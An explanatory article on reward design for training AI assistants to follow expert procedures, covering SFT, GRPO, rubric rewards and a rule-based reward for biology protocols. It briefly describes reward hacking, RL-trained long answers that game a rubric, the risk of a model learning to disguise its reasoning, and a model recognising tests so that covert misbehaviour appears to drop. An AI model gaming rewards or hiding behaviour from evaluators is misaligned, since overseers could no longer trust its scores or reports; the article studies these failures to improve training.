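# Reward design for training AI assistants to follow expert procedures

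## Procedures, imitation and reward: the background

AI assistants are language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly want them to follow procedures written by experts, such as a laboratory protocol, a clinical guideline, a method of therapy, or a company's rules on refunds. Training for such work usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to copy examples of expert text. In the second, the model makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward design is the choice of what those scores measure, and it is hard because text can sound like expert work even when it skips steps in the procedure.

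Suppose a parent tells an assistant that their baby has a fever. A long answer might say that a high temperature is very common in young children and usually passes within one to four days, and that the parent should offer plenty of fluids, check on the child during the night, avoid too many blankets, and consider paracetamol if the baby is distressed. All of this agrees with *High temperature (fever) in children*, an advice page for parents from Britain's NHS. The advice is sound for most children but dangerous for a six-week-old with a temperature of 38.2°C. The same page lists 38°C or more in a child under three months as a reason to call the NHS's urgent advice line, and rules out paracetamol for babies under two months.

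Another answer is four sentences long. It opens with the referral advice that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher needs urgent medical assessment, and that a baby of any age who is hard to wake, struggling to breathe or turning blue or grey needs an ambulance. Questions follow about the baby's age, the thermometer reading and whether any of those signs are present.

The short answer follows the outline of *Fever in under 5s* (2019), a guideline for clinicians in England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The clinician first checks airway, breathing, circulation and level of consciousness for immediately life-threatening features, then sorts the child's signs with a traffic-light table. Red signs include grunting, a bulging fontanelle, and a temperature of 38°C or more in a child under three months. In a telephone assessment, a child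 with a red sign but no immediate threat to life needs to be seen face to face within two hours. A child with an amber sign also needs to be seen face to face, but the clinician judges how urgently. A child with only green signs can stay at home, provided the clinician tells the parents when to seek help again.

A procedure, such as a protocol, guideline or rulebook, is the set of steps an expert community prescribes, including their order, conditions and prohibitions. Adherence is how fully an output or a conversation carries out the procedure. Fluent imitation is output that has the wording and form of expert work but omits, misorders or misapplies its steps. For example, a page-long answer that suggests paracetamol for a six-week-old without asking the child's age omits a step and misapplies advice meant for older children.

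The parent's message, "My baby has a fever", is a real prompt from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Physicians wrote two criteria for it. One requires the answer to convey enough urgency without alarmism and to include an emergency referral that stands out from the surrounding text. The other requires the answer either to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give conditional advice covering the likely situations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares replies from two trained versions of one small model. A reply of 10,890 characters failed both criteria, and a reply of 5,277 characters met both. The example shows that a long answer can miss what physicians wanted, but it is a single prompt that the paper picked as an especially clear case, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the criteria.

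Adherence is also distinct from getting the right result. An assistant that sends every feverish baby to hospital will be right about the six-week-old without having asked any questions. Conversely, a nurse can work through the whole table by telephone, find only green signs, correctly advise home care, and learn the next day that the child has meningitis; NICE warns that the classic signs of bacterial meningitis are often absent in infants. A score based only on what happened to the baby would favour the assistant over the nurse. This matters a lot for training, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and referring everyone scores well until the test cases include healthy children.

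### Learning from examples

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, since in its training data one quiz question usually follows another. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each token of those answers. The quantity that training pushes down is the average negative log-likelihood of the example's tokens:

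$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t^* \mid x,\, y_{<t}^*\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t^*$ is the token the expert wrote at position $t$, $y_{<t}^*$ is everything the expert wrote before it, $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the token. A token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it probability 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it probability 0.1.

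This formula ignores what each token is for, so a small improvement on stock phrases can lower the loss as much as learning the rule that matters. Take an expert reply of 200 tokens in which 10 tokens carry the age threshold and the referral, and the other 190 are reassurance and general advice. Suppose the model starts out giving probability 0.8 to each ordinary token and 0.1 to each decisive one. Raising the ordinary tokens from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.112, slightly more than the 0.110 from raising the decisive tokens from 0.1 to 0.9.

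In practice, training improves how well a model reproduces both the decisive steps and the rest of an expert's example. A model that reproduced every example perfectly would include the decisive steps, but no model does, and a falling loss is weak evidence about which part it has learned. As *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out, the loss corrects the model more strongly when it gave the demonstrated token a lower probability. But a low probability doesn't show that a token matters to the procedure, since an expert's odd turn of phrase can be as improbable to the model as a dosage limit it has never seen.

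*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that only a small fraction of the tokens in a correct solution to a reasoning problem are decisive, meaning that replacing one of them makes the final answer wrong. In the paper's examples, replacing "calculate" with "determine" does no harm, but replacing "consider" with "break" leads to a wrong answer. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured how the weight of the loss was distributed in a set of questions and answers about housing law. Citation strings accounted for 81% of it, and the answers that the training was meant to teach accounted for 5%.

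Heimann and Jacob then gave answers, citations and connecting prose equal shares of the loss. On a measure of how well the model separates true from false answers, where 0.5 is chance, one 9-billion-parameter model went from 0.56 before training to 0.65 with ordinary SFT and 0.76 with equal shares. Its recall of the right citation rose from 0.58 before training to 0.99 with ordinary SFT and 0.98 with equal shares. Removing the loss on most of the surrounding text taught the answers equally well but cut citation recall to 0.38, so training on that text helped the model recall citations. The experiment tested facts about statutes against known labels and did not train a model to follow steps. The same arithmetic should still apply to any expert text in which a short decision sits inside a lot of customary wording, such as clinical advice.

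### Learning from scored attempts

SFT maximizes the probability of each of the expert's tokens given the expert's previous tokens, so its loss never measures what the model would write on its own. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own output. The model being trained, called the policy, produces a complete answer or conversation, called a rollout. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, and the update makes rollouts with high numbers more likely in order to maximize the policy's expected reward.

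A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, since it may be a triumph on a difficult prompt or a failure on an easy one. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward it should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the work on rubric rewards has since adopted. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and each rollout's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage $\hat{A}_i$ by comparison with the rest of the group:

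$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. With four rollouts for the fever prompt and some invented rewards, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.255:

| Rollout | Reward | Minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rule first, then age and danger signs | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| Asks the age, gives no referral rule | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
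| General advice, referral near the end | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| General advice, no referral | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the top rollout and lowers it for those in the bottom two, with a cap on how far any token's probability can drive a single step. Exact values vary because, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation (dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would give the top rollout +1.36) and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

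If all four rollouts earn the same reward, the formula sets every advantage to zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whether the answers were all excellent or all useless. Verma treats this as the method's one blind spot. A policy therefore needs some skill before RL can help, because at least one rollout in the group has to do better than the others.

When three rollouts tie and one scores higher, dividing by the standard deviation gives the winner an advantage of +1.73 whether it won by 0.8 or by 0.02. A gap of 0.02 may be only scoring noise, but the update weights it just as heavily. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division because it inflates the advantages on questions where the answers vary little in correctness. Without the division, however, questions that the model nearly always fails but occasionally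 gets right carry less weight.

Like the SFT loss, GRPO in its basic form does not distinguish the important tokens from the rest, because every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If a long answer scores highest in its group because it mentions the age threshold, the update reinforces both the threshold and the platitudes around it. Comparing rollouts over many groups can correct this, as long as some answers contain the threshold without the platitudes and receive a higher reward.

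Most versions of GRPO also subtract a KL penalty from the objective. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the SFT model it started from. A larger penalty coefficient keeps the policy's output closer to the reference model's, which preserves what the policy learned from examples but limits what it can learn from the reward.

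### Where the reward comes from

An outcome reward scores the final result, which in the fever case would be whether the assistant arrived at the right level of care. A process reward scores the steps along the way, such as whether the assistant checked for danger signs and whether it established the age before mentioning medicine. *DeepSeekMath* tried both kinds on mathematics. In its process version, a trained model scores each reasoning step, the algorithm normalizes those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalized scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Credit now varies within the rollout, but the good first step still gets only half its own score because of the mistake that followed it.

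Outcome rewards are easy to supply in mathematics or programming, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the tests. No program can decide whether a reply to a worried parent was clear enough. Developers therefore write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria in ordinary language, and use a language model as a judge to decide whether an output meets each one. Aggregation is the rule that turns the verdicts into a single number. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual form, a weighted sum:

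$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Criteria can concern results, steps or style, so a rubric may contain outcome and process rewards side by side.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs rubric writers to include 7 to 20 items per question. Essential items, meaning critical facts or safety checks, have a weight of 5; important ones have 3 or 4; optional ones, such as helpful style, have 1 or 2; and common mistakes have −1 or −2. For example, one essential item for a question about kidney stones is that the answer identifies a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test. The instructions say that an answer lacking an essential item is invalid, but if the weights are simply added up, the answer loses only 5 points, which other items can make up.

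The training judge, which supplies the reward during training, should not be the only one to assess the finished model, because the policy has learned what that judge accepts. Scores also vary widely among judges that had no part in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports scores for one untrained model on HealthBench's physician-written criteria under three judges. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the paper's training judge, gave it 78.0, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 54.1 and GPT-5.6-luna gave 33.7. GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nevertheless ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. Comparing models under one judge can therefore be informative, but absolute scores and comparisons across papers with different judges usually are not.

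Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward in a way that fails to achieve, or even damages, what the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early systematic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and found that training against an imperfect copy of that model first raised the gold score and then lowered it.

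The same process produced the 10,890-character fever reply. The model that wrote it had been trained by RL on a summed rubric, so RL does not necessarily prevent the kind of answer that might be blamed on imitation. In the same experiments, SFT on example answers from the same rubric dataset improved on the untrained model's performance on the physicians' criteria, while RL on the summed rubric worsened it.

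## What the imitation stage teaches and how reinforcement learning takes over

RL can only reinforce behaviour that the policy already sometimes produces. Practitioners call this the cold-start problem, and Verma lists a reward stuck at zero among the standard failures of a training run. The main reason to start with an imitation stage is to avoid this problem.

### The cold-start argument

Suppose a telephone triage procedure has six steps, and the reward is 1 for a rollout that carries out all six and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that an untrained model includes each step with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A complete rollout then has probability $0.1^6$, or one in a million. If $p$ is the probability that one rollout succeeds, the probability that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success is

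$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts per prompt, the chance of at least one success on a given prompt is about 0.000008. A run over 10,000 prompts would most likely produce no successes, so GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

Suppose SFT raises the probability of each step to 0.7. A complete rollout then has probability 0.118, and 63% of groups contain at least one. The model still omits at least one step in nearly nine out of ten attempts, but on most prompts RL can now compare a successful rollout with failed ones.

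The gradient of the expected reward shows the same thing:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first factor in the sum is the policy's probability of writing answer $y$, so a perfect answer that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect on the update. SFT has no such factor because it trains on stored expert answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the two methods, accordingly calls SFT essential when the policy is unfamiliar with the task or cannot produce enough good samples.

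Partial credit weakens the argument. If each step earns a sixth of the reward, a rollout that completes two steps scores higher than a rollout that completes one, and RL can improve the policy from there. But partial credit doesn't help with a step that the policy never takes, such as a check that only one laboratory uses.

RL also doesn't help if the program that computes the reward cannot parse the output. In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) train a model to plan research as a graph of searches and summaries that lead to one final answer. A plan with malformed code or a circular dependency gets zero reward, even if its content is sensible. They therefore start with SFT on examples from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, and keep only the examples that pass the validity checks from beginning to end. RL can then use its samples to compare better and worse plans instead of unreadable ones.

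SFT also supplies vocabulary and facts, such as the citations in the housing-law experiment, and it can supply basic competence. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model whose earlier training included little mathematics. After SFT on worked solutions, RL started with a training reward of about 60%. Two methods that mixed imitation and RL from the beginning started near zero and never got past 30% in 500 steps.

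### Form without method

The calculation above assumed that SFT makes each step more likely. SFT may instead make text that resembles the step more likely, and the loss falls in either case.

In 2023 several groups reported that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies had nearly caught up with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's replies lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

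The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. A second reply from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's replies and 98% of the imitator's. Crowdworkers without expertise could easily mistake this style for quality.

Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 questions and answers like those in the factual test, its score rose from 20 to 27. So SFT can teach content if the examples cover it. These models were weak by today's standards. The tests also scored final answers and overall impressions, so they can't show whether a model that gets the answer right also gets the steps right.

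In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked a model's reasoning steps before and after imitation training. They had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write two reasoned solutions to each of 10,178 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce those solutions. For each of 1,273 test questions, they took one solution Qwen3-8B wrote before fine-tuning and one it wrote after, split both into steps, and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. They also gave the judge the question and the correct answer, and instructed it to ignore tone and fluency. The study did not use RL, so the judge's assessments did not serve as a training reward.

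| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps with a factual error, Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with a factual error, first clinician | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps with a factual error, second clinician | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

The two clinicians independently labeled the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and agreed on 82% of the labels. They found lower error rates than the judge did, and a smaller increase, about 13 points. Across all the language-model judges and judging instructions in the audit, the increase ranged from about 8 to 20 points, with Kimi-K2.6 at the top, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

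In one example, both versions of the model choose the right option, but the fine-tuned one confuses an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Across the 784 questions where both versions reached the right answer, 22.1% of steps were faulty before fine-tuning and 37.5% after. Keeping only solutions with correct answers, a standard way to prepare SFT data, would let most of these errors through.

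Answers can improve while explanations get worse because the exam is graded only on the letter chosen. SFT turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones, and in 123 of them the correct option had been the runner-up among the untrained model's 64 answers, so a modest shift in votes was enough to get those questions right. Writing like the teacher takes more medical knowledge than the small model had, so it couldn't back up each claim. The decline was worst in steps that propose or weigh diagnoses, where the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%, although a judge who knows the answer may be too harsh on reasonable hypotheses that turn out to be wrong.

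Part of the effect came from the examples. The teacher had seen the correct answer when writing 4.3% of its solutions, and removing these cut the increase from 16.0 to 11.8 points per question on a 500-question subset. Larger students got worse by less. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its share of faulty steps fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. SFT seems riskiest for a model that can copy an expert's manner but lacks the expert's knowledge. The audit counted false statements but did not check for missing or misordered steps, so it covers only part of adherence.

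### Does SFT memorize?

An assistant that learned one version of a procedure has to follow a newer version when it appears in the prompt, for example after a committee lowers a threshold or a company rewrites its refund policy.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) took a model that had already been through some SFT and compared the effects of more SFT and of RL on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right. Under the new rules, success in the text version of the card game fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with more SFT and rose to 15.0% with RL. Accuracy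 per navigation step fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with more SFT and rose to 91.8% with RL.

The gain from RL in the card game is small, and the model still lost 85% of the games. The drop under SFT is much larger, and later work has mostly tried to explain it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the drop to training on one fixed set of instructions, which a model can ignore without raising its training loss. With varied instructions and examples that included written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's own puzzles and arithmetic tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that another influential comparison trained only briefly.

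The amount of data also matters. RL with eight rollouts per prompt trains on eight answers, where SFT usually trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per prompt did worse than RL. SFT on about 138,000 answers, the same number RL had used, did about as well as RL, even though about 98,000 of those answers were wrong. SFT on the best mixture of answer sources did better than RL.

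That mixture took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model, so the result shows that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary. None of these experiments used an expert procedure, but they suggest that an easy precaution when fine-tuning on one is to include examples under several versions of the rules, with the current version in the prompt.

### One stage after another

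Training usually consists of a single SFT stage followed by a single RL stage. Several papers reported that blending the two worked better, but Limozin and colleagues traced much of the apparent advantage to software bugs. To save memory, training software splits a batch of examples into pieces and adds up their gradients. In one configuration of DeepSpeed, a widely used library, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer. This weakened the SFT baselines but not the blended methods, which ran on other software. A smaller bug weighted answers of different lengths incorrectly.

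Fixing both raised the average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 on one set of benchmarks. With RL added, the corrected sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best of five blended methods. Outside mathematics, one blended method still scored higher, at 62.5 compared with 59.9.

An imitation stage can also do harm. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well, and 1,000 hard mathematics problems. SFT on a stronger model's solutions lowered its average on competition benchmarks from 24.6 to 16.3. RL after SFT raised the average only to 17.4, while RL without SFT left it at 24.5. Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 examples and started from models without instruction training, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Training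 on a small number of difficult examples may disrupt methods that already work for a model without teaching it new ones.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, repeats the cycle. Its developers first tried RL with no SFT at all. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. This fits the cold-start argument, since a base model that solves one problem in six gives RL plenty to work with. For R1 itself the developers ran four stages:

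1. SFT on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. RL on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT of the original base model on about 800,000 examples. About three quarters were reasoning examples, which the developers sampled from the model after stage 2 and filtered for correctness and readability.
4. RL on a wider range of prompts, with checkable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety.

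In stage 3, the policy learns to imitate its own best outputs, much as in Hou and colleagues' best mixture. This could help with procedures when the original examples are poor, as with customer-service logs that include operators' mistakes. But the filter then has to identify correctly executed procedures, and the MedQA audit suggests that checking the final answer is not enough.

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024) was an early use of two training stages to teach a model a written policy, the company's safety specifications. A reasoning model first receives a user's request with the relevant part of the policy, and writes its reasoning and a reply. A judge that also has the policy discards weak examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and run SFT on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it.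 In the RL stage, a judge with access to the policy scores the replies. The judge isn't given the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to disguise it. In OpenAI's own tests, SFT alone and RL alone each gave results between those of no safety training and the full method.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, used the same method to teach a short set of rules against covert misbehaviour. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which explains an unknown part of the drop. Rubric rewards, which spread during 2025, closely resemble the method's second stage but use separate criteria for each prompt instead of a single policy. Hussain and colleagues also keep the order of the stages, but they use a program that checks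 validity to do the filtering before SFT.

### Imitation as part of the RL stage

CHORD, the method that Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, propose, does not have a separate imitation stage. They had watched a model's accuracy during SFT on another model's solutions and seen it fall at first, climb above its starting level, and then slip again as the model overfitted. CHORD therefore trains on expert examples and the policy's own rollouts at the same time, with a weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

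$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

SFT followed by RL is the special case in which $\mu$ starts at 1 and then jumps to 0. One version of CHORD lowers $\mu$ gradually, from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps. The other fixes it at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss on each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's current probability for that token. The multiplier is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero for tokens that are almost certain or very unlikely under the policy.

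| Training | AMC (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general) | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| RL only | 52.1 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Longer SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, falling $\mu$ | 60.8 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

Tool use, where the model has to call the right function with the right arguments, is the task closest to following a procedure, and there CHORD leads RL alone by only 1.4 points. Longer SFT before RL did slightly worse than RL alone on these tasks and produced replies averaging 489 tokens, compared with 315 for the expert and 118 for RL alone. CHORD's margins over SFT followed by RL are also uncertain, because Limozin and colleagues list it among the methods whose SFT baselines may need an audit, though they did not test it. Zhang and colleagues also tried CHORD on medical questions without checkable answers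 and report faster learning and a higher final reward than with RL alone, but a higher training reward is weak evidence of better medical answers.

The token weights slow the learning of procedural rules that are new to the model. If the policy gives a dosage limit a probability of 0.001, the multiplier is about 0.001, and the model learns the limit very slowly from the expert example. The weighting protects the model's existing behavior, but it brings back some of the cold-start problem for these rules.

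Expert examples can also supply the reward. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) score each rollout by how close its embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, is to that of a human-approved reply. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares replies, Qwen2.5-7B won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after RL with this reward, and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL. But with a different set of examples, the combination lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 25.0 to 17.4. The SFT runs used one of the frameworks in which Limozin and colleagues found the averaging bug, so the advantage over SFT may be overstated.

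Supervised Reinforcement Learning, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, compares individual steps. It splits an expert solution into actions and gives the policy the problem along with the expert's first few actions. The policy reasons in its own words and then writes the next action. The reward depends only on how closely this action matches the expert's:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of elements in matching stretches of the two texts, and $T$ is the total number of elements in both. Output in the wrong format earns −1. Partly matching actions earn partial credit, so the policy can learn from problems it never solves, provided it follows instructions well enough to produce usable attempts.

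On the 1,000 hard problems where SFT had done harm, the method raised the average from 24.6 to 27.6, and ordinary RL on final answers afterwards raised it to 28.3. These scores measure correct answers, which the similarity reward never checked. When the reward compared whole solutions instead of single steps, the average was 25.9. Without a filter that drops prompts whose rollouts all earn nearly the same reward, it was 24.7, hardly better than no training. The same method was used to train a coding model to repair real software. Given the files that needed changes, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems, compared with 5.8% for the untrained model and 8.4% for an earlier SFT model trained on different examples.

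The reward compares wording, which is a poor guide to meaning in some procedures. If the expert action is "Never give paracetamol under two months" and each word counts as an element, the opposite instruction, "Always give paracetamol under two months", matches five of the six words and scores 0.83, while the correct paraphrase "No paracetamol until the baby is two months old" scores 0.40. Similarity to an expert's text is safer for actions with a standard form, such as software commands, than for advice in ordinary language.

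## Rule-based rewards for steps, order and detail

A reward that compares wording can give a high score to an instruction that means the opposite of the expert's. One way to avoid this is to make the model write each step in a form simple enough for a program to check its parts separately. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for biology protocols in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*. They trained a model called Thoth with a reward called SCORE, which compares the number, order and details of the steps with those of a reference protocol. SCORE doesn't use a language model as a judge, so it takes little compute and always gives the same protocol the same score.

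### Turning prose into comparable parts

Thoth starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each answer has four sections: the model's reasoning, an outline in code, the same steps in ordinary English, and a safety note. In the outline, every step consists of one action, the objects it acts on, and parameters such as times and temperatures. The instruction "Centrifuge the lysate at 12,000 g for 10 minutes at 4°C" becomes

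```
{"action": "centrifuge", "objects": ["lysate"], "parameters": ["12,000 g", "10 min", "4°C"]}
```

The program only matches actions that use the same verb in both protocols, so "spin" would get no reward where the reference has "centrifuge". Each prompt therefore includes a list of allowed actions. In the test set, the list contains only the reference's actions if there are fewer than four, and otherwise adds one to four distractors. The list makes the test easier than real laboratory work, where nobody gives the model the right verbs in advance.

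To make the references, Sun and colleagues collected more than 23,000 published protocols, kept about 12,000 after cleaning, and had GPT-5 Chat turn those into questions with structured answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed the results, and doctoral students checked samples. A high SCORE therefore means that an answer agrees with a language model's version of a published protocol.

### How SCORE adds up

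SCORE begins with two gates, and an answer that fails either one gets zero. The format gate requires all four sections in the right order and an outline that the program can parse. The consistency gate compares the outline with the English version. Both must have the same number of steps, and at least 95% of the items in each outline step must appear in the matching English step. If a step has fewer than 20 items, every item must appear, since 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%.

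The second gate matters because the rest of the reward depends only on the outline. Without it, the model could write a good outline and then give the scientist English steps that don't match it. But the gate only checks that the outline's words appear in the English, so "Do not centrifuge the lysate at 12,000 g for 10 minutes at 4°C" would pass even when the outline includes that centrifuge step.

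The next term compares the number of steps. If $d$ is the difference between the generated and reference step counts, and $N$ is the reference count, the score is

$$f(d) = \begin{cases} \cos\left(\dfrac{\pi d}{2M}\right) & \text{if } d < M \\ 0 & \text{if } d \ge M \end{cases} \qquad M = \max(1, \lfloor 0.6N \rfloor)$$

For a five-step reference, $M$ is 3. An answer scores 1 if it has five steps, 0.87 if it has six, 0.5 if it has seven, and 0 if it has eight. Missing steps lower the score as much as extra ones, so an answer with two steps also scores 0.

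A length penalty reduces this score if the steps average more than 30 words. The paper describes the reduction as proportional, but its formula divides the score by the average length. Taken literally, the formula would cut the score by 97% when the average rose from 30 words to 31. Dividing by the ratio of the average length to 30 would fit the description better.

The order term is 1 if the generated actions are identical to the reference actions, or if deleting some actions from one sequence produces the other. Otherwise it is 0. If the reference is "harvest, lyse, centrifuge, quantify", then "harvest, lyse, quantify" scores 1 and "harvest, centrifuge, lyse, quantify" scores 0.

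To score the details, the program works from left to right and pairs each generated action with the next unused reference action that has the same verb. For each pair, it divides the number of objects the two steps share by the number of distinct objects in either, with some credit for related names. It compares parameters in a similar way, but only if the objects overlap by at least half. This comparison uses fragments of words, so 37°C can get a little credit where the reference has 4°C. Parameters count half as much as objects, and a multiplier lowers the score of a step that is far from its reference position.

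For an answer that passes both gates, the whole reward is

$$\text{SCORE} = r_{\text{scale}} \times \left[\text{Order} + \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{(i,j)\in W} m_{ij}\left(\text{Obj}_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Par}_{ij}\right)\right]$$

Here $r_{\text{scale}}$ is the step-count score after the length penalty, $W$ is the set of paired steps, and $m_{ij}$ is the position multiplier. $\text{Obj}$ and $\text{Par}$ are the overlaps of objects and parameters. The bracket has a maximum of 2.5, of which order contributes 1.

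An invented protocol for extracting protein has five steps: wash the cells, lyse them (break them open), centrifuge the lysate, transfer the liquid to a new tube, and measure the protein. The table applies the formulas to several attempts at this protocol, assuming that no step is too long and that all details are correct unless stated otherwise.

| Generated protocol | Count | Order | Details | Share of maximum reward |
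|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| All parameters of one step wrong | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| One extra step at the end | 0.87 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| No lysis step | 0.87 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Centrifuging before lysis | 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| Three extra steps at the end | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 0 |

Centrifuging whole cells leaves the protein inside them, so the fifth protocol would fail in the laboratory. It still earns 59% of the maximum because SCORE adds the order term instead of multiplying by it. Sun and colleagues chose addition to keep training stable and to give partial credit for imperfect details. They also tried multiplication, which made little difference. It produced exactly the reference's order in 25.2% of protocols, compared with 25.5% for addition.

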